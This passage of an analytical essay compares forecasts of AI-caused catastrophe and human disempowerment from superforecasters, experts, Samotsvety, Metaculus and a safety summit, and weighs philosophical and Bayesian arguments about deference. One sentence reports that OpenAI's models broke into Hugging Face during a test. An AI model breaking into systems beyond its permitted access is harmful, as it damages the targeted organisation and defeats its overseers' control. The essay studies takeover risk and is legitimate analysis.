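The superforecasters' estimate for 2100 rose by about an eighth. Their estimate for 2030 rose tenfold, though that is an increase of only 0.09 percentage points. Because the later group had only about four years to consider instead of eight, the implied average risk per year rose more than fifteenfold. Superforecasters now see a small danger in the next few years instead of almost none, but they think the century as a whole is about as dangerous as before.

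Even the small rise for 2100, from 2.13% to 2.4%, is uncertain, because the two groups aren't the same people. The XPT's figure comes from 88 superforecasters, and LEAP began with 60. A few different people answering could easily have caused the change.

The experts' estimate fell by more than half, probably because FRI asked different specialists. It chose LEAP's for their professional standing, whereas the XPT's had volunteered. Four years of surprisingly fast progress are unlikely to have reassured AI specialists. Most of the gap that made the XPT famous disappeared when FRI changed how it chose the experts. Their figure for 2100 was 5.6 times the superforecasters' in 2022 and 2.1 times in 2026.

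FRI's summary doesn't give how many people answered this survey or how widely their answers varied. The survey closed several weeks before OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test, so the forecasts don't reflect that.

### Faster progress and smaller disasters

FRI also asked panellists for forecasts assuming slow or rapid AI progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. FRI reports that the median expert gave a 2% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 in the slow scenario and 10% in the rapid one.

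According to Insider.gr, both groups' overall estimates roughly doubled when they assumed rapid progress. For superforecasters that would mean about 5% by 2100, the same as the median expert's estimate without that assumption. So someone who trusts superforecasters but is sure that AI will soon surpass humans should use something like 5%, which is still low compared with the panels described below.

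Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because society has less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would ever reach 10% of humanity. Some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules first. Good Judgment's reviewers disagreed with Carlsmith at the same step.

The superforecasters do expect those smaller disasters. They gave a 70% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050, compared with 62% from the median expert and 35% from the median member of the public. Dividing each group's chance of a catastrophe by 2050 by its chance of a smaller event estimates how likely a catastrophe is if a smaller event happens. The result is about 1.3% for superforecasters and 3.2% for experts. These are ratios of medians, so they are rough, but they suggest that superforecasters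 aren't generally relaxed about AI. They think serious accidents are likely but very unlikely to lead to a catastrophe by 2050.

### Panels that give higher numbers

In September 2022, while the XPT was still running, 13 members of Samotsvety gave a combined estimate of 25% for the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100. This assumed that no other catastrophe happened before the kind of strategic, planning AI in Carlsmith's argument existed. Like the superforecasters, Samotsvety's members had earned their reputation by forecasting well over short periods. When a reader asked about the difference from the XPT, the reply under FRI's results suggested that Samotsvety's members may have thought about AI for longer and might understand the technology better. The XPT had the advantages of a larger sample and payments for good forecasts.

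Part of the difference comes from the definition. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks literal human extinction is about 25% likely if AI takes over. Multiplying Samotsvety's 25% by his figure gives a rough extinction risk of 6%, which is 16 times the XPT superforecasters' 0.38% instead of 66 times. Greenblatt's figure covers the 300 years after a takeover, so the extinction risk by 2100 would be lower. Samotsvety's members might also expect an AI takeover to be deadlier or milder than he does.

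Metaculus forecasts are harder to interpret because they depend heavily on the question. Alexander noted that the site's estimate for an AI catastrophe rose from 6% to 15% in the year after the XPT began. Later forecasts are for other questions, so they don't show whether that trend continued. They include two that Dickens found hard to reconcile in July 2025, 0.3% for human extinction and 12% for a collapse in population. When Metaculus gave more weight to users with better records, the 12% became 3.7%.

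An undated post, *Probability of AI caused disaster*, combines two other Metaculus questions. The middle half of users put the chance of a disaster killing at least 10% of the population between 14% and 52%. If one happened, the middle half put the chance that AI was the main cause between 15% and 75%. Multiplying the two low ends gives 2.1%, and multiplying the two high ends gives 39%. A reader could therefore use these forecasts to support the superforecasters' estimate or one almost twenty times as high. A commenter on *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* notes that different people answer each question in such a series, so the product may not match anyone's opinion.

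Metaculus users also have little reason to take these questions seriously. A forecaster who writes as Linch pointed out that nobody gets a score if everyone is dead, and that some users had joked about forecasting low for this reason. He thought one of his comments had arguably moved the site's estimate by about 10%.

The newest high figure comes from a survey of people attending the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, an invitation-only meeting for leaders in the field. In February 2026 the organisers asked, "What is the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100?" The 59 answers they could publish had a median of 25% and a mean of 34%. They ranged from 5% to 95%, and nine people said 70% or more. The question doesn't mention AI, so the answers include other causes. Respondents also interpreted "disempowerment" differently. One didn't count a future in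 which people's considered preferences still had a major influence, even if those people were gone. Another put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment, which they thought might not be bad.

| Panel | Date | Event, by 2100 | Group's estimate | Who answered | How they came to be on the panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP superforecasters | May to June 2026 | AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years | 2.4% | From a panel of about 60 | Accuracy in earlier tournaments, mostly on geopolitics |
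| LEAP experts | May to June 2026 | The same | 5% | From a panel of over 300 | FRI chose them for their standing in their fields |
| Samotsvety | September 2022 | Misaligned AI takes over, if no other catastrophe comes first | 25% | 13 | Members of a group of successful forecasters |
| Metaculus | July 2025 | Human extinction from any cause | 0.3% | Users of the site | Anyone can join and pick questions |
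| Metaculus | July 2025 | Population falls by over 95%, any cause | 12% | Users of the site | Anyone can join and pick questions |
| Safety leaders | February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, any cause | 25% | 59 | Invited to a summit on existential risk and agreed to publication |

Some panels look alarming only because they define catastrophe broadly. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* covers a study in which 272 experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. Their definition included any loss of over $100 billion, so the study is much closer to LEAP's question about smaller events than to its question about mass death.

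*The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) describes a panel made up of AI systems, the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, which involves Tetlock. Its AI forecasters put the chance that AI will kill about a tenth of humanity below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050. Both LEAP groups' medians are also below those limits. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, nobody knows how well AI systems' skill at ordinary forecasting questions carries over to other kinds. Deferring to AI forecasters therefore has the same problem as deferring to superforecasters. The AI forecasters may also be partly repeating the published estimates in the table.

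### Concern brings people into the field

People who think AI might kill everyone are more likely to make a career of preventing it. This raises the average estimate among specialists even if studying the subject never changes anyone's mind.

Suppose, hypothetically, that 1,000 people look into AI risk. A hundred conclude that the risk is 30%, and the other 900 conclude that it is 1%. Half of the first group then go to work on AI safety, as do 5% of the second. The field now has 50 people who say 30% and 45 who say 1%, so its median is 30%, even though the median of the original 1,000 was 1%.

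Readers of the summit survey raised this problem. One thought the organisers had chosen guests partly for sharing a particular set of views, and the organiser accepted that this was fair for an event about existential risk. Another pointed out that people who worry about AI's present harms, and often call themselves AI ethicists, would be unlikely to attend. But the bias may not all run in one direction. A third reader thought the summit might have left out some of the sharpest critics of its consensus, and named Yudkowsky among them, who is far more pessimistic than the median guest.

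People who have studied a danger for years may also give higher estimates because they understand it better. A single survey can't separate this from the selection effect, since either would produce a field of worried people. It would help to know what these people believed before they joined the field. The LEAP experts' much lower median is some evidence that selection matters a lot, because they also know about AI. But many of them, such as economists, haven't specialised in its dangers.

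### Forecasters qualify on other subjects

Superforecasters avoid this problem because they aren't selected for their opinions about AI, so in that respect they are a fairer sample than the summit's guests. But, as Sempere noted, they qualified mainly on geopolitical questions and may have learned from them to expect little change. Selecting people this way would do no harm if skill at those questions were unrelated to how they judge AI. It would help if the same habits worked for AI, and it would introduce a bias if those habits made people too doubtful of unprecedented events.

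Samotsvety's 25% forecast shows that people with good short-range records don't always give low estimates. Samotsvety's members may have differed from the XPT's superforecasters because they knew more about AI or because they were more worried to begin with. Probably both reasons apply, but a group of 13 is too small to tell.

However a panel is chosen, its members also disagree widely, which the median doesn't show. One reader calculated from the XPT data that the middle 90% of participants' estimates of AI extinction by 2100 ran from about one in a million to 37%, excluding seven people who answered exactly zero. AI researchers' answers to surveys vary widely as well. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania quotes a December 2024 survey in which a quarter of researchers put the chance of extinction or extreme disempowerment at 1% or less, and another quarter put it at 25%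 or more. He writes that outsiders can usually trust a consensus of experts, but that there isn't one on this question.

### Picking a panel

Someone who defers on AI risk usually wants to avoid judging the arguments herself, but she can't sensibly choose a panel without a view about AI. If she thinks AI will be like other big changes, which people have mostly managed, superforecasters are the natural choice. If she thinks it will be unlike anything before, their experience counts for less and she'll prefer people who have studied AI's dangers. Much of the disagreement between the panels is about this same question of whether AI will be like earlier changes.

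People who repeat these numbers make the same choice, sometimes without saying so. IDM reported that the XPT put the chance of human extinction from AI this century near 3%, which was the AI experts' figure. The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) contrasted the superforecasters' 0.38% with the 30.5% chance that nine forecasters gave in 2023 of AI killing most of humanity by 2200. Carissa Véliz, an Oxford philosopher interviewed by the newspaper, thinks the superforecasters are probably nearer the truth and that predictions vary so much because "we are clueless".

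AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* goes further and rejects every panel's number, on the grounds that none comes from a validated model or method. One of its two writers, Arvind Narayanan, advises LEAP and thinks it extremely valuable, so the objection is only to forecasts of existential risk. Rejecting every number removes the need to choose between panels, but someone deciding how much to spend on AI safety then has no number to start from.

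Averaging the panels doesn't avoid the choice either, because she would need a reason to prefer one set of weights. If the LEAP superforecasters' 2.4% and the safety leaders' 25% were about the same event, giving the superforecasters 80% of the weight would produce 6.9%, and giving the safety leaders 80% would produce 20.5%.

The best reason to prefer one panel would be a better record on AI questions. Some of the smaller disasters in LEAP's survey could happen soon, but whether or not they do, the result will hardly favour either group, because their forecasts are so close. Both groups said that if such an event happened by 2050, there was an even chance it would happen by 2035. That implies a 35% chance by 2035 for superforecasters and 31% for experts.

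## How far should another person's number move one's own?

After choosing a panel, a person still has to decide how far to move towards its number. Someone who puts the risk at 33% and has some trust in superforecasters could reasonably end up almost anywhere between 33% and 0.38%. Since the mid-2000s, philosophers have argued about a simpler version of this problem, in which two people who have the same evidence and are equally good at judging it, called epistemic peers, reach different conclusions.

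### Disagreement between equals

David Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, imagines two friends splitting a restaurant bill in their heads. They have done this many times and are equally reliable. One gets $43 each and the other gets $45. Christensen thinks the friend who got $43 should now be about as confident in $45 as in $43, since one of them has made a mistake and she has no reason to think it was him rather than her. If he had said $450, more than the whole bill, she could fairly assume the mistake was his.

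In *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007), Adam Elga turned this into a general rule, the equal weight view. When someone disagrees with you, you should think yourself as likely to be right as you would have before either of you had thought about the question. If you would have given each of you an equal chance of being right, you should still do so. If you instead favoured yourself a little each time, then after a hundred disagreements you would believe you had been right in most of them and conclude that you were the better judge, although nobody had checked any of the answers.

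Elga thinks the rule doesn't require people to give up most of their moral and political opinions, though it seems to. Two people who disagree about abortion usually also disagree about many connected questions. Each thinks the other has a poor record on those questions, so neither regards the other as a peer. Both sides of the AI dispute can make the same argument. An alignment researcher may think superforecasters are wrong about how fast AI will improve and how easily people could control it, and superforecasters may think the same about her.

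In *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*, Christensen (2011) limits this escape by arguing that you shouldn't judge the other person's reliability using the reasoning behind your side of the dispute. You can discount your friend's answer because he has had four glasses of wine, but you can't conclude from his answer of $45 that he is bad at arithmetic.

Thomas Kelly (2010), in *Peer Disagreement and Higher-Order Evidence*, objects that giving peers' opinions equal weight makes the original evidence irrelevant. Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 20%, and one peer says 20% while the other says 80%. If they split the difference, both end at 50%, whatever the evidence supported. On Kelly's total evidence view, they should weigh the evidence together with both opinions, so the person who judged the evidence correctly should move less. He accepts that many independent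 opinions on one side can outweigh the evidence.

Kelly's view seems right about the ideal answer but is hard to apply, because people who judge the evidence correctly feel as sure as people who misjudge it. Alexander was right to keep most of his 33% if the case for AI risk is strong, but he should have dropped much further if it is weak. To find out which, he has to judge the case himself, and someone who could do that reliably would have little need to defer.

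Gregory Lewis's Effective Altruism Forum essay *In defence of epistemic modesty* (2017) argues for deferring much more. Lewis holds that an opinion deserves no extra weight for being one's own. He thinks people should work out who is most likely to be right, count themselves among that group only as far as an outsider would, and adopt the group's overall view. He distinguishes the probability that seems right on one's own judgment from the probability one holds all things considered, and thinks the second should guide decisions. For AI risk, though, most of the difficulty is in working out who is most likely to be right.

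### Are superforecasters and AI researchers peers?

The Forecasting Research Institute found that superforecasters and specialists in the XPT were equally accurate overall on the questions that had resolved, and that the specialists were closer on AI. Someone who knew only these records, and none of the arguments, would rate the two groups roughly equal, perhaps with a slight preference for the specialists on AI. This is somewhat weaker support than the popular argument for partial deference assumes. As a commenter in *Are very low P(doom) estimates epistemically justifiable* summarizes it, superforecasters beat supposed experts when they had something at stake, so people should also give their views some weight on existential risk.

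Peers also need to have the same evidence. A former Metaculus employee who had spent a lot of time talking to professional forecasters often found that they hardly knew the arguments for AI risk and had no interest in them. When a colleague suggested that the forecasters might simply disagree, the former employee replied that people who disagree have understood an argument and have an answer to it, and that these conversations weren't like that. This is one person's impression, and it doesn't fit the sceptics who spent 80 hours on FRI's adversarial collaboration. It would be more reasonable to treat them as peers.

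In that study, forecasting ability didn't clearly separate the two camps either. Alex Lawsen, a participant, wrote in a comment under Rosenberg and colleagues' announcement that several of the concerned participants had short-range records as good as the superforecasters' or better. He expected the sceptics as a group to do only slightly better on questions unrelated to AI. Another commenter elsewhere guessed that 30 to 60% of people working full-time on AI safety would become superforecasters if they put in the time. If that guess is roughly right, the superforecaster title mostly shows who chose to make the hundred or so forecasts it requires.

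The same commenter thinks subject knowledge matters more on some questions than on others. Chess experts would obviously predict the best move in a position better than superforecasters would. Deciding whether to fund an organisation is also a kind of forecasting, and few people would expect superforecasters to do it better than grantmakers. The commenter puts geopolitics at the other extreme, where subject knowledge matters least, and couldn't say where long-range AI questions fall between chess and geopolitics.

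The answer may differ between the steps of the argument. Someone could trust researchers about whether dangerous AI is feasible and hard to make safe, and superforecasters about how governments and companies would respond to a disaster. With the numbers from Carlsmith's report and the Good Judgment reviews, this gives

$$0.65 \times 0.80 \times 0.40 \times 0.25 \times 0.05 = 0.26\%$$

for permanent disempowerment by 2070. That is half of the 0.5% that the superforecasters' own answers imply, because they were more worried than Carlsmith about the early steps. Giving each group the part it seems to know best doesn't necessarily produce a number between the two.

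There is also the matter of counting heads. If one person disagrees with 88 superforecasters and everyone gets equal weight, her own opinion counts for about 1%. But 88 people with similar training and information don't supply 88 independent opinions. If the correlation between any two members' errors is $\rho$, the average of $n$ such people is as accurate as the average of

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

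independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, the 88 are worth two. If the person's own errors had nothing to do with theirs, her opinion would then deserve a third of the weight. Nobody has measured the correlation for extinction forecasts, and it can't be measured without outcomes. The same discount applies to her side if she got her 33% from a circle of friends who all read the same essays.

### What a low forecast is evidence of

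Counting opinions as votes ignores how they came about. A low forecast is evidence against high risk only to the extent that it would have been less likely if the risk were high. Bayes' rule makes this precise. Let $S$ mean that the case for high risk is sound, and let $L$ mean that the panel gives a low forecast. Then

$$P(S\mid L) = \frac{P(L\mid S)\,P(S)}{P(L\mid S)\,P(S) + P(L\mid \neg S)\,P(\neg S)}.$$

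Suppose you start at 50% for $S$. You think the panel would very probably give a low forecast if the case were unsound, say with a probability of 90%. You also think it would probably do so if the case were sound, because its members learned on questions where little changes, so you put that at 70%. After seeing the low forecast, your probability that the case is sound should be

$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.5}{0.7 \times 0.5 + 0.9 \times 0.5} \approx 44\%.$$

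The fall from 50% to 44% is small because you expected a low forecast whether or not the case was sound. A high forecast would have moved you further, to 75%, because under the same assumptions it had a 30% chance if the case was sound and a 10% chance if not.

To turn this into an estimate of the risk itself, suppose the risk is 40% if the case is sound and 1% if it isn't. These figures are also invented. The table varies only the chance of a low forecast if the case is sound.

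| Chance of a low forecast if the case is sound | Chance that it is sound, after a low forecast | Resulting estimate of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% | 20.5% |
| 70% | 44% | 18.1% |
| 40% | 31% | 13.0% |
| 10% | 10% | 4.9% |

Much of the disagreement about deference is about which row is right. People who favor the top rows think superforecasters would have given a low number even if there were a sound argument for a higher one, while people who favor the rows near the bottom think the forecasters would probably have noticed such an argument.

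Past cases help a little. One commenter in *Are extreme probabilities for P(doom) epistemically justifed* thinks that extending past trends often beats expert opinion but could have led people to reject the possibility of nuclear weapons. The superforecasters' low forecasts for AI tests are a more direct example of missing a real change, and they are evidence for the top of the table. But someone might be poor at predicting test scores and decent at judging an argument.

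The rule also limits how much a second low forecast can add. FRI chose the sceptics for their low forecasts, so another low number from them was likely whether or not the case was sound. Even if their final 0.12% were independent of the XPT's 0.38%, with the same 70% and 90% likelihoods, it would lower the chance that the case is sound only from 44% to 38%.

### Splitting the difference in two ways

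Most people who defer pick a number between their own and the panel's instead of estimating these probabilities. This amounts to giving the panel a weight, and the size of that weight depends on what they are averaging.

Alexander went from 33% to between 20 and 25%, as he explained in Astral Codex Ten, against a superforecaster median of 0.38%. If we treat that as an ordinary average of probabilities, the weight on the panel is

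$$\frac{33-25}{33-0.38} \approx 25\% \quad\text{to}\quad \frac{33-20}{33-0.38} \approx 40\%.$$

The other common method averages log odds. The odds of an event are $p/(1-p)$, and their natural logarithm is $-0.71$ for 33%, $-1.10$ for 25%, $-1.39$ for 20% and $-5.57$ for 0.38%. On this scale the panel's estimate is far from Alexander's original one, and the same calculation gives the panel a weight of only 8 to 14%. This is only an illustration, since Alexander said he relied on intuition.

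The choice of averaging method matters as much as the weight does. Giving equal weight to estimates of 33% and 0.38% yields 16.7% if we average probabilities and 4.2% if we average log odds. When Robins gave the superforecasters 60% of the weight in 2026, he averaged probabilities and got 17.4%. Averaging log odds with the same weight would have given him 4.9%.

Averaging probabilities makes sense when one of two pictures of the world is right and you don't know which. If there is a 50% chance that the risk is 33% and a 50% chance that it is 0.38%, the overall risk is 16.7%. Averaging log odds fits better when everyone has the same picture and makes errors that multiply, as in a chain of steps like Carlsmith's. The dispute over AI has some of each, because people disagree about whether AI will resemble earlier technologies, and those who agree on that can still give slightly higher or lower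 estimates at every step.

Averaging log odds also gives a lot of influence to anyone who names a tiny number. Eli Lifland reports that the AI researcher Andrew Ng, in a statement for the AI Insight Forum, put the chance of AI causing extinction in the next hundred years at 1 in 10 million. Averaging that equally with 33% gives 16.5% using probabilities and 0.02% using log odds. Hardly anyone can tell a risk of one in ten million from one in a hundred thousand, so it would be odd for the answer to depend so heavily on the difference. Averaging probabilities has the opposite problem, since the result barely changes whether the panel says 0.38% or one in ten million.

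### Does a forecaster need a model of AI?

Some people think the right weight is close to nothing. In a short post, Thomas Larsen, who writes for the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts how AI will develop, argued that superforecasters' views on AI risk should cause "basically no update". He gave four reasons that could justify deferring to someone:

- They have a visibly good record in exactly the domain in question, because people who are sensible in one area often have strange views in others.
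- Their field selects strongly for correct beliefs, as mathematics does, because others can check the work.
- They regularly make clear, correct arguments that change your mind.
- They are much smarter than you and probably honest.

Larsen thinks none of these applies. Superforecasters have badly underestimated AI's test scores. In open contests, such as one on AI progress in 2025, the best entrants he recognised were specialists in AI risk, though he admits that the people he recognises are a biased sample. He thinks becoming a superforecaster is much less selective than becoming a mathematician. The few he has talked to seemed reasonable but didn't know much about AI. He would no more defer to a superforecaster for their intelligence than to someone with a perfect score on the SAT, the American college entrance test.

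A professional forecaster replied that they agreed, which leaves anyone who defers to forecasters in an awkward position.

Larsen's list is mostly sensible, but it concerns individuals. The XPT's 0.38% is the median of 88 people's forecasts, and a median can be more accurate than nearly all the forecasters behind it, even if none of them is an expert. Two of Larsen's points are also weaker than they look. He knew of no systematic superforecaster predictions about AI's real-world effects, but he doubted they would have been good. LEAP has since collected some, and the revenue forecasts were too low while the economic forecasts were about right. He also asks for a track record in the exact domain being forecast, which nobody can have for human extinction.

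A longer reply made this last point more broadly. An estimate of AI risk depends on the technology, on regulation and on how quickly people adopt AI, and nobody has a verified record in all three. The reply's author thinks "domain expert" here often just means someone with strong opinions about a complicated subject. If the field gives no reliable feedback, everyone's judgement is weaker, including Larsen's. People tend to move from "there is no clear expert" to "so I can trust myself", a step the author calls massively overrated.

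The reply also called Larsen's reasoning somewhat circular, because he uses his own view of AI to decide that the superforecasters' arguments are bad, and then uses that judgment to dismiss their disagreement with him. Larsen answered that most of the dispute is about which base rate to use, and that AI is more like a new species than a normal technology. He agreed that he was relying on his own views, but he thinks that is legitimate when judging whether someone makes good arguments, since he has only his own views to judge them by. He also said he had offered other reasons.

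Christensen's restriction lets Larsen discount the panel for its low test forecasts and weak filter, which don't depend on his view of AI risk, but not for his opinion of the superforecasters' arguments or his comparison of AI with a new species, which are part of what the two sides disagree about. On Kelly's view he may rely on those too if they are correct, though an outsider can't tell that they are just because he believes it. People who call a high estimate overconfident can be circular in the same way. One of the six meanings Lifland lists for the word is that the estimate is too far from that of someone the person should defer to, which assumes an answer about whom to defer to.

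The reply's author wanted someone to work out how much the missed forecasts should count. The XPT's numbers allow a rough estimate. If its superforecasters and AI specialists start with equal weight, the average of their extinction forecasts is 1.7%. The four AI results, counted as one surprise, favour the specialists by about 2.5 to one, which raises their weight to 71% and the average to about 2.3%. Even this increase assumes that the group that predicts test scores better is better at predicting extinction by the same margin.

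So the misses are a good reason to prefer the XPT's specialists to its superforecasters, but they don't justify an estimate anywhere near 33%, because those specialists said 3%. Someone who wants a higher estimate has to rely on other people with good records on AI progress. According to the reply, there are some, including Lifland and Kokotajlo, but they are easier to find after the results are known, and they also have to be right about what happens after powerful AI exists.

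### When an argument fails to persuade

Mathers, the XPT superforecaster who defended the follow-up study in March 2024, gave a different reason for taking superforecasters seriously. He claimed only that an argument that fails to persuade careful people is probably weak. He made an exception for arguments that need technical knowledge the listeners lack, and was open to the possibility that the argument for AI risk is one. He said he wasn't claiming that superforecasters are well calibrated on AI or that the risk really is about 1 in 1,000, and that the case for that was not very strong.

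This is a subtler form of deference, in which people become less confident in their own reasoning without adopting anyone else's number. Mathers thinks a sound argument would probably have persuaded people, so the lower rows of the table above are closer to the truth.

Mathers accepted that the concerned side probably needs longer arguments because history supports the sceptics, but he didn't think this helped its case. He argued that a position deserves no extra credit for being hard to argue for, and that such positions are usually wrong.

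He also thought the two sides had different temptations. If the people working on AI safety are right, they are among the most important people in history, whereas a superforecaster loses little by admitting that the risk is 2 or 3% instead of 0.1%. Academic philosophy had also made him wary, because it is full of arguments with plausible premises that convince their inventors and hardly anyone else. He was moved instead by a much shorter argument, that if people create agents more powerful than themselves, those agents may end up dominating them. He regards this as a kind of weak base rate, drawn from the history of empires.

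His argument needs one correction, because a low final estimate doesn't by itself show that an argument is weak. The final estimate also depends on where the person started. An argument that multiplies the odds by ten takes someone from 0.1% to 1% and someone else from 20% to 71%. The change in a person's estimate is a better measure. The median sceptic in the follow-up went from 0.10% to 0.12%, which multiplies the odds by only 1.2, so the case for AI risk still looks weak by that measure. But the sceptics had already been through the XPT, and their starting estimates may already have reflected that case.

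Mathers doesn't think low forecasts make the problem unimportant. He points out that a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction would justify spending a small part of the world's income on prevention, which is far more than is spent now. MacAskill and the philosopher Hilary Greaves use a similar figure in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* to argue that people can do a lot for the distant future. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that many of the sceptics thought their own forecasts were worryingly high. One saw no reason for the policy response to differ between a 1% and a 25% chance of 60% of humanity dying.

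That is true only of cheap policies. With eight billion people alive, a measure that removed a tenth of the risk of extinction would save 800,000 lives on average if the risk were 0.1%, and 160 million if it were 20%. A government that values a life at $1 million should be willing to pay up to $800 billion in the first case and $160 trillion in the second. Both figures are far above what anyone spends on AI safety, so deferring wouldn't change the decision to spend more. It would change the decision about a measure that cost $10 trillion, as a long halt to AI development might.

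### Deferring to people with high estimates

These tests also apply to the safety leaders who gave a median of 25%. They have no record on extinction either. Their field does not select for correct beliefs as mathematics does, because nobody can yet check its conclusions about takeover. Anyone thinking of deferring has to judge for themselves whether the leaders' arguments are good. By Larsen's standards, then, a newcomer shouldn't adopt the leaders' 25% any more than the superforecasters' 0.38%, and he says that people should defer less in general.

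Bayes' rule gives a similar result. Because concern draws people into the field, its members would probably give high numbers even if the case were unsound. Suppose the chance of a high estimate from safety leaders is 80% if the case is unsound and 95% if it is sound. For someone who starts at 50%, that estimate raises the probability that the case is sound to 54%. If she also takes account of the superforecasters' low forecast, using the earlier figures, she ends at 48%. The two panels' estimates differ enormously, but she ends up close to where she began because each panel gave roughly the estimate she would have expected whether or not the case was sound.

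Some researchers defer on narrower questions, for better reasons. One wrote that on AI timelines she now defers heavily to engineers who test and study the newest models, because they understand the conceptual arguments she considers most important and have far more hands-on experience than she does. Their experience is a good reason by Christensen's standard, since it doesn't depend on their conclusions. Their grasp of the arguments she already finds important is a riskier reason, because choosing people that way tends to select those who agree with her. Her reasons also support trusting them only about timelines.

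Forecasters with good general records don't all give the same estimate, either. One contributor to *Are extreme probabilities for P(doom) epistemically justifed* says that the reason to defer to superforecasters, their record, applies equally to Metaculus, and that Metaculus scored better on AI in the most relevant comparison they know of. They think Metaculus forecasters as a whole expect AI sooner and see more danger than superforecasters do, though they admit that Metaculus's answers are inconsistent across questions. Deferring to "AI researchers" as a class would mean including Ng's estimate of one in ten million.

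### What deference costs a group

Deferring can make each person more accurate and still leave the group worse off. Larsen gives three reasons. People who constantly adjust to one another produce fewer new ideas. Opinions can spread because others hold them, without anyone checking the reasons. People also end up with beliefs they can't explain as well as the person who first held them. He would rather people stated their own view, even if this made the average statement less accurate.

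Suppose ten people estimate the risk independently. Five say 30% and five say 1%. They publish their numbers, and each then moves halfway to the group's average of 15.5%. The two estimates become about 23% and 8%, and after another round, about 19% and 12%. Someone who surveys the group now finds them in fair agreement and may take that as confirmation, although nobody has learned anything about AI.

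Averaging can also count the superforecasters twice. Someone who moves from 33% to 22.5% because of the superforecasters' 0.38% has given them 32% of the weight. If a reader then averages that 22.5% equally with the 0.38%, she gets 11.4%, which gives the superforecasters 66% of the weight when she thought they had half.

The person who accused Larsen of circularity agrees that cascades are a problem but doubts that telling everyone to trust their own reasoning would fix it. People's social circles, including those of people who worry about AI, influence which objections they look for and which information they take seriously. The critic suggests arguing from your own view, saying which parts of your opinion come from other people, and letting outside views influence what you do. This is close to Lewis's distinction, and to the compromise Alexander considered but seems not to have adopted.

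This advice would be easier to follow if surveys asked respondents for two estimates, one based only on their own reasoning and one that also took other people's views into account. The XPT partly did this by having participants forecast alone before they joined a team. But the question materials quoted published estimates, including Ord's and Carlsmith's, so participants may have deferred somewhat even in their first forecasts.
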